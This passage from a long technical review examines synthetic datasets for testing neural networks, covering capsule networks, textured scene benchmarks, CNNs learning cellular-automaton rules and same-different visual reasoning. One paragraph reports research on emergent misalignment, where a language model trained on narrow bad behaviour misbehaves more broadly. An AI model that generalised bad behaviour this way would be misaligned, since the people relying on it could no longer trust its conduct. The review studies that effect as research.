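Levi and van der Wilk extended this idea in SynDaCaTE by recording the intermediate steps towards the answer as well. They wanted to test capsule networks, which are designed to find an object's parts and then assemble them into a whole. Researchers usually train and score these networks on naming the object, which doesn't show whether the networks find its parts.

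In SynDaCaTE, lines make up ten kinds of character, and characters make up ten kinds of word. The generator records the position, thickness and brightness of every line, so Levi and van der Wilk could split the task into finding the lines in an image and recognising a character from its lines.

They first trained CapsNet, a well-known capsule network from 2017, on the whole task of naming the character in an image. They trained both CapsNet and a modern CNN on between 100 and 60,000 images. The CNN was much more accurate when training images were scarce. This result alone does not show whether CapsNet had trouble finding the lines or recognising characters from them.

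Next, they trained another CNN to find the lines. They froze it and fed the output of its last internal layer, instead of the image, to new copies of CapsNet and the modern CNN. Both now learned from far fewer labelled characters and reached very similar accuracies. CapsNet had gained more from the information about parts, so Levi and van der Wilk concluded that its bottleneck was finding the parts.

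The evidence for this is good but indirect, because they didn't train CapsNet itself to find lines. They also compared a CNN of their own design with a public version of CapsNet that mostly used default settings, and trained both for only 5,000 steps, so some of CapsNet's difficulty could come from slow training. Starting from the parts reduces the number of character labels needed, but not the total amount of labelling, because the CNN that supplied them was trained on 60,000 images with labelled lines.

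The second half of the task, identifying characters and their positions from lines, also left room for improvement. Given the exact lines from one to three characters in random order, a Transformer designed for sets had less than a tenth of the error of the other networks tested, as long as it had at least two layers. Doubling the width of a one-layer version barely helped.

### Making fair comparisons

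Funke and colleagues recommend five checks for studies that compare people with networks:

1. Isolate the property of interest from other differences between the two.
2. Test both under conditions that are as similar as possible.
3. Distinguish a mechanism that is enough for the task from one that the task requires.
4. Test whether the finding holds in other settings.
5. Watch for human bias in the design and the interpretation.

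Most of this also applies to comparing two networks. The test of deformable convolutions on RDE is an example of poor isolation, since the network that used them was also much narrower than the others. The improvement from Lambda layers shows that they help, but not that the task requires them. Funke and colleagues make the same point about same-different tasks, where an ordinary network did well without the feedback connections that earlier researchers had thought important.

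Funke and colleagues illustrate the need for similar conditions with an earlier study by Ullman and others, who kept cropping or blurring photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it dropped by 0.71 on average. For computer vision models, the drop on the same crops was only 0.14, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that the models lacked something critical to human vision. But they had chosen the crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose crops by testing a BagNet, its confidence in the right answer dropped by 0.99. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one measures a share of people and the other a single network's confidence, but the network clearly also had a sharp limit, at different crops.

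An experiment with loops shows why it is important to test a network on variations of the original images. A ResNet-50 scored 99.95% on the originals, while people scored 88% in a similar test. The researchers then tried 15 variations without retraining the network. It did well on some, including loops with more segments, but fell to about chance on several where the width or colour of the lines changed. Its high score on the originals therefore did not show that it had learned what a closed line is. People did just as well with white lines as with black ones.

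The variations also showed that ResNet-50 did not depend heavily on the loose ends that BagNet seemed to use. When the distracting lines also had short segments, BagNet failed but ResNet-50 still did well. A shortcut in a benchmark is therefore a reason to doubt what a high score means, but it doesn't prove that a particular network used it.

### Simplicity and realism

Simple images make a failure easier to interpret. If a network can't order plain rectangles, poor lighting or confusing textures can't be the reason. But a method can also succeed because the images are simple. Karazija and colleagues had this concern about methods that divide a scene into objects without labelled examples. The usual tests showed objects in plain colours, so a method could do well by grouping pixels of the same colour. Several methods already did so well that they were hard to rank.

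CLEVRTEX is based on CLEVR, a popular set of rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders, but it covers the objects and background with materials such as brick and fabric. All ten methods in the original comparison had a lower average intersection over union on CLEVRTEX than on CLEVR. A modified version of SPAIR had the best score on CLEVR, 66%, but found no objects on CLEVRTEX. GNM dropped from 60% to 42%, which was the best result on CLEVRTEX. Some of the other drops are less certain, because scores on CLEVR varied a lot between runs. eMORL's score on CLEVRTEX rose from 13% to 30% after its developers updated it.

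A more realistic benchmark can still be controllable if researchers can add each complication separately. Karazija and colleagues made one version with textured objects on a plain background and another with plain objects on textured backgrounds. Textured backgrounds alone reduced SPAIR's score to zero. GNM scored lower with textured objects (26%) than with textured backgrounds (50%), but it scored 42% with both, so the difficulties don't simply add up. The separate versions also had fewer images, which may have affected the scores.

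I expect simple images to be better for finding a cause, and textured images to be better for testing whether that cause still matters in a harder scene. Tests on photographs are still needed with both. Karazija and colleagues acknowledge that CLEVRTEX does not fully close the gap to real images, and Courtois and colleagues warn that a network with all the right properties on their datasets might not do well on natural images.

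Synthetic data can also be realistic in structure without looking like photographs. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026) argue that synthetic data for testing interpretability methods usually lack the hierarchy of natural data, in which broad categories contain narrower ones. They generate abstract data points from random clusters that have this hierarchy and known mathematical properties. The variables behind each point are also known, which provides a ground truth, and the researchers could recover them from a network's internal activity with a simple linear method.

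Researchers can also run the simple and natural versions side by side. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) does this for emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more widely. Artificial data let the researchers separately vary subject similarity, task similarity, task difficulty and what the model had learned beforehand, which is hard to do with ordinary text. The misbehaviour spread in qualitatively similar ways in both settings. This is some reason to take the artificial version seriously, although similar patterns can have different causes.

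## Where do convolutional networks stop learning patterns made by cellular automata?

Cellular automata suit this kind of test because researchers can choose the size of the rule. Lei and colleagues used them to look for the most complicated patterns that three standard CNNs could learn. The networks learned small rules almost perfectly and large ones hardly at all, with a fairly abrupt change in between. In their paper's title, the researchers call these failures "intrinsic limitations" of CNNs. The change appears real, but it could also come from the training or the task, and the experiment does not separate these causes well.

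### From a rule to an image

The simplest automata, called elementary, have a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next state depends on its current state and on those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so a rule is a table with eight entries. This is the table for rule 30:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
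|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state of centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as the binary number 00011110, equals 30, hence the name.

Lei and colleagues start their example with the ten cells 1001110110. The row wraps around, so the last cell is the left neighbour of the first. The first cell is a 1 with a 0 on each side, and the table gives 1 for 010. The second is a 0 with a 1 to its left and a 0 to its right, and 100 also gives 1. The next three cells have the combinations 001, 011 and 111, which give 1, 1 and 0. Doing this for all ten cells produces the second row, and applying the table to the second row produces the third:

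- Row 1: 1001110110
- Row 2: 1111000100
- Row 3: 1000101111

For the main experiments, the program starts with a row of 224 random cells and updates it 223 times. Stacking the rows gives an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The CNNs take separate values for red, green and blue, so they receive three identical copies of the image. Only the first row is random, but with two states per cell there are about 10<sup>67</sup> possible first rows, so a repeat is practically impossible.

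The program then shuffles the pixels of each image to make a negative control. The control has the same number of pixels of each value as the original, so a network can't succeed by counting them, as it often could in the two-shapes task. The network has to tell images made by one rule from their shuffled copies, and each new rule requires training a new network.

### How large is a rule?

Larger automata can have more states per cell (*n*) and more neighbours that affect each update (*k*). The table needs one entry for every combination of states that a cell and its *k* neighbours can take, or *n*<sup>1+*k*</sup> entries. Each entry can hold any of the *n* states, so the number of possible rules is *n* raised to the power *n*<sup>1+*k*</sup>. Elementary automata have *n* = 2 and *k* = 2, which gives 8 entries and 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 rules. With three states, there are 27 entries and about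 7.6 trillion rules.

Lei and colleagues measure difficulty by the latent space entropy, the natural logarithm of the number of entries:

*S* = ln(*n*<sup>1+*k*</sup>) = (1 + *k*) ln *n*

For elementary rules, *S* = ln 8 ≈ 2.08. The table below gives some larger cases. An image contains 224 × 223 = 49,952 updates, and dividing this by the number of entries gives the average number of times each entry comes up per image. The 4,000 images are the training images made by the rule.

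| States *n* | Neighbours *k* | Table entries | *S* | Uses of each entry in one image | Uses in 4,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.08 | 6,244 | 25 million |
| 3 | 2 | 27 | 3.30 | 1,850 | 7.4 million |
| 2 | 10 | 2,048 | 7.62 | 24 | 98,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 19,683 | 9.89 | 2.5 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 14 | 32,768 | 10.40 | 1.5 | 6,100 |
| 4 | 12 | 67 million | 18.02 | 0.0007 | 3 |

*S* is a logarithm, so adding 2 to it makes the rule table about seven times as long. Lei and colleagues describe *S* as the information needed to encode a rule, but the information needed to write out a random rule is proportional to the table's length. A two-state rule with *k* = 2 takes 8 bits, and one with *k* = 10 takes 2,048.

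*S* also depends only on *n* and *k*, not on the contents of the rule table, so the elementary rule that turns every cell to 0 has the same *S* as rule 30. This matters less for large rules picked at random, because very few of them have a simple pattern in their tables.

### What the experiment found

Lei and colleagues tested VGG19, ResNet18 and GoogleNet with *n* from 2 to 6 and *k* from 2 to 20, and picked five rules at random for each setting. They converted test accuracy *A* into a "loss of predictability":

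Loss = 100% × (1 − *A*) / (1 − 0.5)

Loss here runs from 0% for a perfect network to 100% for one that guesses at random, and an accuracy of 75% gives a loss of 50%. This loss is used to report test results and is different from the loss minimized in training.

The networks learned small rules well. On rule 30, VGG19 reached nearly perfect accuracy in fewer than 100 passes through the training data, whether fine-tuned or fully retrained. On smaller, 50-by-50 images from all 256 elementary rules, the fully retrained version learned every rule perfectly, while the fine-tuned version fell short of a perfect score on four rules that can produce chaotic patterns.

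Performance fell as either *n* or *k* increased. When Lei and colleagues plotted the loss against *S*, results from different combinations of *n* and *k* followed a single curve. They fitted it with a logistic function:

Loss = 100% / (1 + e<sup>−(*S* − *S*<sub>x</sub>)/*w*</sup>)

Here *S*<sub>x</sub> is the value of *S* at which the loss reaches 50%, and *w* sets how gradually the loss rises. It rises from about 12% at *S*<sub>x</sub> − 2*w* to about 88% at *S*<sub>x</sub> + 2*w*. The networks began to fail as *S* approached 10. Full retraining moved the transition to larger values of *S* and made it sharper, but did not remove it.

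The single curve suggests that the size of the table matters more than the distance between the relevant cells. Increasing *k* spreads these cells over a wider part of the row, whereas increasing *n* does not. A rule with two states and 12 neighbours covers 13 cells and has *S* = 9.01, while a rule with four states and six neighbours covers only 7 cells but has *S* = 9.70. If distance were the main obstacle, the first rule should be clearly harder to learn.

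The curve is less informative about individual rules because the loss is an average over five of them. An average of 50% could mean that the network was right three-quarters of the time on every rule, or that it learned some rules perfectly and others not at all. The results varied a lot near the transition, especially for retrained VGG19, so Lei and colleagues used a fitting method that gives less weight to outliers. An average curve can look smooth even if individual runs either succeed or fail, as they did on the two-shapes task and the Game of Life.

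### Two puzzling details

The methods section probably misstates *k*, the number of neighbours, which would hinder anyone trying to reproduce the images. It describes a set of two-state rules with *S* = 7.62 and *k* = 2, but the formula gives *S* = 2.08 for two neighbours. An *S* of 7.62 requires *k* = 10.

The numbers given for these five rules, which lie between 997,448 and 1,058,637, are also strange. In the usual numbering, a randomly picked two-state rule with 2,048 entries almost always has a number more than 600 digits long. A rule with a number near one million would return 0 for at least 2,027 of its 2,048 entries. Its images would turn almost entirely to 0 after the first row, and it would not be representative of rules of that size.

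More likely, the numbers are sums of the positions of all entries that return 1. If positions run from 0 to 2,047 and half the entries return 1, the sum should be about 1,048,000, and all five numbers are within 5% of that. The elementary rules in the same passage (8, 18, 4, 22 and 19) also fit, because positions 0 to 7 add up to at most 28, whereas elementary rule numbers normally go up to 255. The paper does not confirm this explanation. If it is correct, the rules could be properly random, but the numbers would not identify them, because different positions can have the same sum, as 1 and 7 do with 2 and 6.

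### Beating the control without learning the rule

A network can do perfectly on this task after learning only one of the rule's eight entries. Under rule 30, three 1s in a row always have a 0 below the middle one. About half the pixels in a typical rule 30 image are 1s, so the forbidden pattern (three 1s with another 1 below the middle) appears about 3,100 times in a shuffled copy. A single filter could detect it by adding those four pixels and subtracting 3, which leaves a positive number only when all four are 1. Apart from a possible stray match at the edges, where the filter runs off the image, the positive results would add up to zero for every rule 30 image and to thousands for every shuffled copy.

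For some rules, a network wouldn't even need that much. Rule 204 copies every cell unchanged, so its images are vertical stripes. Rule 4 keeps only the 1s that have a 0 on both sides, which also produces vertical stripes. A network trained to tell rule 204 from shuffled pixels could look for stripes, and would then probably also accept images from rule 4.

Researchers have faced the opposite confusion with networks meant to classify automata by their overall behaviour, such as whether they settle down or stay chaotic. Rollier, Daly and Baetens (2024) point out in *Convolutional neural networks for automated cellular automaton classification* that earlier networks had learned to identify the local rule instead. A good score can reflect either kind of learning unless the test includes different rules with similar behaviour.

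Stricter controls would help. For example, the program could generate the negative images with a rule that differs from the original in one table entry. These images would look much like the positive ones, so a network would need to have learned that entry to tell them apart. Such negative images would be the automaton equivalent of the "almost true" pictures that Holzinger and colleagues use.

### Why the easy routes run out near *S* = 10

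Partial knowledge of a rule table becomes less useful as the table grows, and we can estimate at what size this happens. The table below is for random two-state rules and assumes that all combinations of cells are equally common. The fourth column extends the forbidden-pattern trick by giving the average number of times one such pattern appears in a control image.

The last column is about a vaguer kind of evidence, the slight influence that a cell in the neighbourhood usually has on the update in a random table. For example, the new cell might be a little more likely to be 1 when that cell is 1 than when it is 0, averaged over the values of the other cells in the neighbourhood. The typical size of this influence is 1 divided by the square root of the number of entries in the table.

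| Neighbours *k* | Table entries | *S* | Appearances of one forbidden pattern | Typical influence of one cell (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.08 | 3,100 | 35 |
| 6 | 128 | 4.85 | 195 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 7.62 | 12 | 2.2 |
| 14 | 32,768 | 10.40 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| 18 | 524,288 | 13.17 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

When *S* is above about 10.1, a forbidden pattern appears less than once per control image on average, so a network that has learned only one table entry will usually have no evidence that the image is a control. The slight influences of individual cells also become hard to detect. In a shuffled image of this size, chance alone produces apparent influences of about 0.45 points. The real influence of one cell drops below that when the table has about 50,000 entries, or *S* ≈ 10.8. A network could succeed at somewhat higher *S* by combining the evidence from all 1 + *k* cells,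 or from several forbidden patterns.

Both estimates are rough, but they are close to the point where Lei and colleagues found that learning began to fail. In both cases, the reason is that the table becomes about as large as the number of updates in one image. The estimates do not show that the networks used either kind of evidence.

In another experiment, they kept a square in the centre of each image intact and shuffled the pixels around it. On rules with *S* = 2.08, GoogleNet lost almost no accuracy until the square was tiny. On rules with *S* = 7.62, its accuracy fell steadily as the square shrank. The steady fall fits the explanation that the network adds up many weak clues from across the image, since a smaller square contains fewer of them. However, a small square could also make the pattern harder to find during training.

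The images still contain enough information to solve the task. Someone who knew the whole table could usually tell an image made by the rule from a shuffled one by checking a single pair of rows. All 224 updates would match the table in an image made by the rule, compared with about half in a shuffled image with two states. But a network must learn a large part of the table to use this information.

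### Can the networks represent the rules?

William Gilpin showed in 2019 that a CNN can carry out the update rule of any cellular automaton. *Learning Graph Cellular Automata* (Grattarola, Livi and Alippi, 2021) summarises his most direct construction for two-dimensional automata. The first layers give each state its own channel, and a layer of 3-by-3 filters then matches every possible input pattern and produces the right output for it.

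The same idea can be applied by hand to rule 30, which returns 1 for four patterns. A filter with weights 1, −1 and −1 computes left minus centre minus right. With ReLU, its output is 1 for the pattern 100 and 0 for the other seven. Similar filters detect 010 and 001. The filter for 011 has weights −1, 1 and 1 and a bias of −1. Adding the four outputs gives the next state of the cell.

To classify an image, a network could compare these predictions with the row below and count the mismatches. A large enough CNN can therefore represent the solution to Lei and colleagues' task at any *S*. But with one filter per pattern, a rule with *S* = 10 requires about 22,000 filters, and VGG19 has 64 in its first layer. VGG19 could instead build up patterns over several layers, but Gilpin's result does not show how well that would work for a random table.

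Limited storage is unlikely to be the obstacle near *S* = 10. A two-state table of that size holds about 22,000 bits, and even ResNet18, which is much smaller than VGG19, has about 11 million weights. Storage is a more serious problem at *S* = 18.02, where the table has 67 million entries with four possible states each, or 134 million bits. ResNet18 probably couldn't store all of that, but it might not need the full table to beat the control.

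Fine-tuning is more restrictive than full retraining because the filters stay fixed. In ResNet18 and GoogleNet, only one fully connected layer follows the filters, and it receives each filter's average output over the whole image. Fine-tuning can therefore only learn a weighted sum of these averages, and for many large rules, there may be no weighted sum that works. This makes the fully retrained networks better evidence of what the architecture can do.

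### Large neighbourhoods with simple rules

Some automata have large tables but short descriptions. In Conway's Game of Life, an update depends on nine cells, so the table has 512 entries. But only the cell's own state and the number of live neighbours matter, which leaves 18 cases. Grattarola and colleagues describe a network for it that is much smaller than one with a filter for every pattern. One layer has five 3-by-3 filters. One filter passes on the cell's own state, and the other four help count its live neighbours. Two further layers then look up each cell's next state separately.

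In *Generalization over different cellular automata rules*, Aach, Goebbert and Jitsev (2021) drew 300 random rules based on neighbour counts, with neighbourhoods of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 cells. Their CNN received several consecutive states of an automaton and had to predict the next one, which required it to infer the rule and then apply it.

On new starting states, the network correctly predicted about 98% of cells for the smallest neighbourhoods, 93% for the middle size and 88% for the largest, against a baseline of about 51%. The formula for *S* gives 6.2, 17.3 and 34.0 for these neighbourhoods, so the larger two would be well beyond the transition that Lei and colleagues found. But a 5-by-5 rule has only 50 distinct cases to learn, and a 7-by-7 rule has 98, because only the counts matter.

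These results show that a large neighbourhood alone doesn't stop a CNN from learning a rule, and that *S* can greatly overestimate the difficulty of an orderly rule. They don't contradict the transition for random rules, since almost no random rule depends only on counts. The patterns in photographs are presumably more orderly than random tables, although it isn't clear how to place them on this scale.

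Aach and colleagues also gave their network far more feedback. The network had to predict every cell, so each training example had a correct answer at every position. Lei and colleagues gave each image only one label. If a network makes a mistake because one table entry is wrong, the label doesn't show where the mistake was. The same CNN might therefore learn much larger random tables by predicting the next row than by telling images from shuffled copies.

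### Too little data or unsuccessful training?

Lei and colleagues report that their datasets appeared large enough for the networks to learn any learnable rule. Near *S* = 10, each table entry comes up about 9,000 times in the training images, which supports this claim and makes it unlikely that unseen entries caused the first failures. At *S* = 18, each entry comes up only about three times, so a lack of data could more plausibly be part of the problem.

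However, a network may see every entry and still be unable to learn them from the labels. If it needs many entries before its score improves, it may get little useful feedback while it knows only a few. Gradient training could then stay near chance for a long time, even with plenty of images. More images don't help with that problem, so a dataset can look large enough in a test of this kind.

The difference between fine-tuning and full retraining shows that where the transition occurs depends on the training procedure. Both used a learning rate of 0.0001 and stopped after 1,000 passes through the data. A network stuck near chance at that point might have learned later, as the older network that Ramapuram and Webb reproduced did.

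Springer and Kenyon's minimal network for the Game of Life is still the clearest example of a training failure on an automaton. It could represent the rule but rarely learned it. Aach and colleagues report that their networks also failed completely to predict three, four or five steps ahead. Grattarola and colleagues connect the need for extra weights to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network learns well because it is likely to contain a small part whose starting weights happen to suit the task.

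That explanation can't apply to VGG19 in quite the same way, since VGG19 already has far more weights than a small rule requires. For a rule with tens of thousands of arbitrary entries, though, even a large network may have few favourable starting points. Ahmed and Davis's success with a different activation function is another reason to be careful, because before their experiments the minimal network's low success rate could easily have looked like a fixed property of networks that size.

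Aach and colleagues tested larger networks. When they trained one on all three neighbourhood sizes, it got about 93% of cells right on the training data and 92% on new starting states of the same rules. Since it made almost as many errors on the training data, a lack of examples was not the main cause. Removing the skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers, increased the error on the training data as well. They attribute this to the known difficulty of training deep networks without such connections.

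The network had still learned something specific to its training rules. Its accuracy dropped to 78% on 30 new rules with the same neighbourhood sizes, and to about 71% on new rules with 9-by-9 neighbourhoods. A general procedure for working out any count-based rule from a few states should have led to a smaller drop, unless those states often gave too little information to identify the rule.

### Is the limit intrinsic?

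The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. Three CNNs that started from ImageNet weights, trained with one set of settings, stopped recognising random automata when the tables became large. Lei and colleagues say they did not test vision transformers or adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading images to the training set. They also acknowledge that black-and-white automata look nothing like the colour photographs used for pretraining, but argue that the similar results from fine-tuning and retraining make the conclusion more robust. Both methods start from ImageNet weights, so the similar results do not rule out the possibility that those weights affected the outcome.

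The paper also compares the transition to the abrupt changes in some hard computational problems as their settings vary. This comparison is speculative. A score that falls from perfect to chance will often look roughly like a logistic curve, whatever the reason for the fall. In physics, a true phase transition becomes sharper as the system gets larger, but the experiment did not vary image size on the hard rules.

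Varying the image size would also test the explanation based on the number of updates. Doubling the width and height of the images gives about four times as many updates. If the networks depend on evidence that adds up across the image, the transition should move up by about ln 4, or 1.4 units of *S*. If the transition didn't move, the cause would more likely be a limit in the network or its training. Setting the weights by hand for a rule just beyond the transition could then show whether the architecture or the training was responsible.

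Researchers would also need a better test of whether a successful network has learned the rule. Grattarola and colleagues used one for automata on irregular networks of cells. They trained a neural network to predict the next state of 1,000 cells that each switch state when more than 42% of their neighbours are alive, then fed its predictions back in for 1,000 steps. Its behaviour stayed close to the real automaton's, even though a small error in the learned rule could have grown at every step. This test can't be used on a CNN that only tells automaton images from shuffled pixels, because such a CNN doesn't predict the next row.

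## Can networks learn relations between parts of an image?

A cellular automaton's pattern fills the whole image, so a network can find evidence of the rule almost anywhere. Other tasks depend on how separate parts of an image relate, such as whether two shapes match or two dots lie on the same curve. Feedforward networks, such as ordinary CNNs, pass information through their layers once, in one direction. In 2018, Ricci and colleagues concluded that relational tasks quickly exceed what these networks can represent. Later experiments overturned much, but not all, of this claim.

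### The 23 problems

The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), which Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011, has 23 problems. In each, a rule divides images of simple black outlines on a white background into two classes. In problem 1, the positive images show two shapes that are identical apart from their position. In problem 9, they show three shapes, with the largest between the other two. Problem 20 is more complicated, because one shape must be the mirror image of the other across a line halfway between them. People learned even this rule from about six examples on average.

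Ricci and colleagues trained nine CNNs on each problem. The networks had two, four or six convolutional layers and first-layer filters 2, 4 or 6 pixels wide. For each problem, the researchers kept the best network's score. They then sorted the problems by their published descriptions, counting those with words like "same" or "identical" as same-different problems and those with phrases like "left of" or "touching" as spatial ones.

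The CNNs did consistently worse on the same-different problems than on the spatial ones. On problem 20, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million training images. Larger networks also did much better than smaller ones on the same-different problems, whereas on the spatial problems the best and worst networks finished within 10% of each other.

Keeping the best of nine scores makes it less likely that one badly chosen network caused the difference. But all nine networks were small by the standards of 2018, when 50 or more layers were common.

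*Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components in Sameness versus Spatial-Relation Visual Reasoning* independently confirmed that CNNs learn spatial-relation problems more easily than sameness problems. The researchers also recorded people's electrical brain activity during both kinds of task and found that the signals differed. They interpret this difference as a sign that people use working memory and attention, which depend on feedback in the brain.

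### Why Ricci and colleagues built PSVRT

SVRT could not show why the same-different problems were harder. The images also differ between problems, with two shapes in problem 1 and three in problem 9, so the images rather than the rules could explain the difference in difficulty. The way the program draws outlines also makes it hard to measure how much they vary.

Ricci and colleagues therefore built the two-shapes generator described earlier, which they call parametric SVRT, or PSVRT. They also used its images for the arrangement task, which the network always learned quickly. If an image has more than two patterns, it counts as "same" when at least two are identical, and its arrangement depends on the average direction over all pairs.

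The researchers trained the network from ten random starts at each value of the three settings. Each run used 20 million images in batches of 50, for a total of 400,000 weight updates.

| Setting | Values tried | Effect on the same-different task |
|---|---|---|
| Item size | 3 to 7 pixels | No significant change |
| Image size | 30 to 180 pixels | Lower final accuracy, and most runs stuck at chance above 60 pixels |
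| Number of items | 2 to 6 | Lower final accuracy |

Each run's score is its accuracy averaged over all of training. A run that never learns scores 0.5, and one that learns quickly and perfectly scores close to 1. Among the same-different runs that learned at all, the score fell from about 0.95 to 0.8 as the images grew or the number of items increased.

### Subtraction templates

Ricci and colleagues suggest that the networks learned "subtraction templates". Such a template is a filter with one region of positive weights and another of matching negative weights. If one pattern has pixels *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and the other has pixels *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the filter computes

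Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*a*<sub>i</sub> − Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*b*<sub>i</sub> = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>(*a*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>)

The result is zero when the patterns match and usually nonzero when they differ. If all the weights are equal, the template compares only the number of black pixels, which is the flaw in the generator described earlier.

One template works for any pair of patterns, so larger patterns should not make the task harder, and they didn't. But a template works only when both patterns fall in the right regions, so the network needs a separate template for each distance and direction between them. For non-overlapping patterns 4 pixels wide, there are 1,380 such arrangements in a 30-pixel image, 6,360 in a 60-pixel image and 62,280 in a 180-pixel image. Ricci and colleagues call this growth exponential, but the number grows roughly with the square of the image width.

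The explanation fits the effect of image size well, but it fits the effect of the number of items less well. The researchers argue that extra items should make almost no difference to a network with templates, yet accuracy fell as items were added. Chance resemblances could be part of the reason, since six items form 15 pairs that could contain a near match in a "different" image, while two items form only one.

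The researchers inferred the templates from the scores without looking for them inside the trained networks. The effect of image size also depends on training, since some of the networks without convolutional layers described earlier did not show it.

Ricci and colleagues argued from these results that machine vision may need feedback mechanisms such as attention and perceptual grouping, which bind features into separate objects. In follow-up work, they gave a network each shape in its own channel, as if the objects had already been separated, and it learned the task easily. The network didn't have to handle different arrangements, because the two shapes were always in the same two places.

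### A deeper network passes

Funke and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, on the same 23 problems. They started from ImageNet weights and retrained the whole network on 28,000 images per problem. It passed 90% on every problem, including the same-different ones, with far fewer images than the million given to the earlier networks. A CNN can therefore solve these problems without feedback connections.

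The result does not show which change made the difference, because ResNet-50 was both deeper and pretrained. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* credits depth, because ResNets exceed 99% on problem 1 while the shallower AlexNet stays at chance. But pretraining mattered too. When Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from random weights, its accuracy dropped only slightly on all but one of the spatial problems, but dropped more on the same-different problems.

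Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found an even larger effect. Their ResNet-50, trained from random weights, never got above chance on similar outlines, even though they searched for good training settings. They trained on 6,400 images instead of 28,000, so depth was not enough with that little data.

The amount of data also affected the pretrained network. With only 1,000 distinct images per problem, it did worse on same-different problems than on spatial ones. Funke and colleagues repeated the smaller set more often to keep the total at 280,000 processed images, so the lower scores came from a lack of variety and not from shorter training.

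A remaining difference in how easily networks learn the two kinds of problem does not mean that they lack something people have, because people come to the test after years of seeing, and nobody knows how many examples they would need without that experience. Funke and colleagues also point out that feedback and feedforward networks are not sharply distinct, because a network with feedback that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a feedforward network with more layers.

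### New kinds of shape

Funke and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on new images, but the program that drew them had also drawn the training images. A network that had learned what "same" means should also recognise it in other kinds of shapes.

*Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* (Puebla and Bowers, 2022) tests this with nine new sets of images that follow the rule of problem 1 but show other shapes, such as polygons, filled shapes or arrows. The researchers retrained ResNets on 28,000 of the original images and then tested them on every set. They scored the networks by the probability that a randomly chosen "same" image gets a higher output than a randomly chosen "different" one. Chance is 0.5, and they call anything up to 0.7 poor. Unlike accuracy, this measure does not depend on the threshold used to separate the two classes.

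ResNet-50 scored above 0.9 on new images of the original kind and above 0.8 on the polygons and open outlines that most resembled them. It did poorly on shapes with randomly coloured lines, filled shapes, arrows and a set called "lines", in which each object is two joined open squares. A 152-layer version and a relation network, which compares the features at every pair of positions, showed the same overall pattern, although the relation network did better on most of the new shapes.

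To give the networks more help, the researchers then trained them on nine of the ten kinds of shape and tested them on the tenth. This improved the results, but all the networks still did poorly on the lines. Training on a second task, judging whether the lower object was to the left or right of the upper one, helped with only some shapes.

Finally, they trained the networks on all ten kinds and tested them on four new ones. The networks judged left and right almost perfectly on the new shapes but did poorly at same-different judgments on three of the four sets. One of these three differed from the lines only by an added horizontal stroke. The networks' most common error was calling different shapes the same.

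Separating the two shapes into different channels raised the score on the version with the added stroke from poor to excellent, but other sets stayed difficult. Puebla and Bowers concluded that learning the relation is beyond current CNNs, and that networks may need some symbolic machinery, meaning a way to represent "same" separately from the objects it applies to. Puebla told Nautilus, a science magazine, that CNNs alone were very unlikely to solve the problem. In the same article, Funke agreed that these networks had not generalised the concept but warned against claiming that CNNs in general cannot do so.

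### Meta-learning

Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) studied that question in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*. They used small CNNs with two, four and six convolutional layers, modelled on those that failed in 2018, but trained them differently.

Ordinary training looks for weights *φ* that give a low total loss over all the tasks, Σ *L*<sub>t</sub>(*φ*). Meta-learning looks for starting weights *θ* that give a low loss after the network has adapted to each task. In the version that Gupta and colleagues used, called MAML, the network adapts with a gradient step of size *α*, so training minimises

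Σ *L*<sub>t</sub>(*θ* − *α*∇*L*<sub>t</sub>(*θ*))

Suppose a network has one weight, *φ*, and two tasks have the losses (*φ* − 1)² and (*φ* + 1)². Ordinary training does best at *φ* = 0, where the loss on each task is 1. One gradient step from there with *α* = 0.25 moves the weight to 0.5 for the first task and −0.5 for the second, which reduces each task's loss to 0.25.

In the experiment, each kind of shape is a task. Training repeats these steps:

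1. Choose a kind of shape and draw a support set of 4 to 10 labelled images, plus three query images.
2. Copy the network and adjust the copy on the support set.
3. Measure the copy's loss on the query images.
4. Change the original weights so that a copy adjusted in the same way would do better on the query images.

A detail that helps only with the support images, such as the angle of a particular corner, does not lower the loss on the query images. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this pushes the network towards features that many images share, including whether the shapes match.

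Ordinary training and meta-learning used exactly the same images of all ten kinds of shape. After ordinary training, all three networks performed at chance on most kinds. With meta-learning, the six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten, but the two-layer network was still at chance on most of them, so depth also mattered.

They then left out one kind of shape at a time from training and tested the six-layer network on it. Its accuracy was about 95% on every kind except arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. Even on lines, the hardest kind, it did better than chance. The table also shows results for ResNet-50 trained only on the original outlines. The two columns use different measures, so only the pattern of scores is comparable.

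| Kind of shape | What differs in a "different" image | ResNet-50 (Puebla and Bowers) | Meta-trained CNN (Gupta and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular polygons, regular polygons, open outlines | The whole shape | Above 0.8 | About 95% |
| Thicker lines | The whole shape | 0.7 to 0.8 | About 95% |
| Random colours, filled shapes | The whole shape | 0.7 or less | About 95% |
| Scrambled | The position of the parts | 0.7 to 0.8 | Clearly below 95% |
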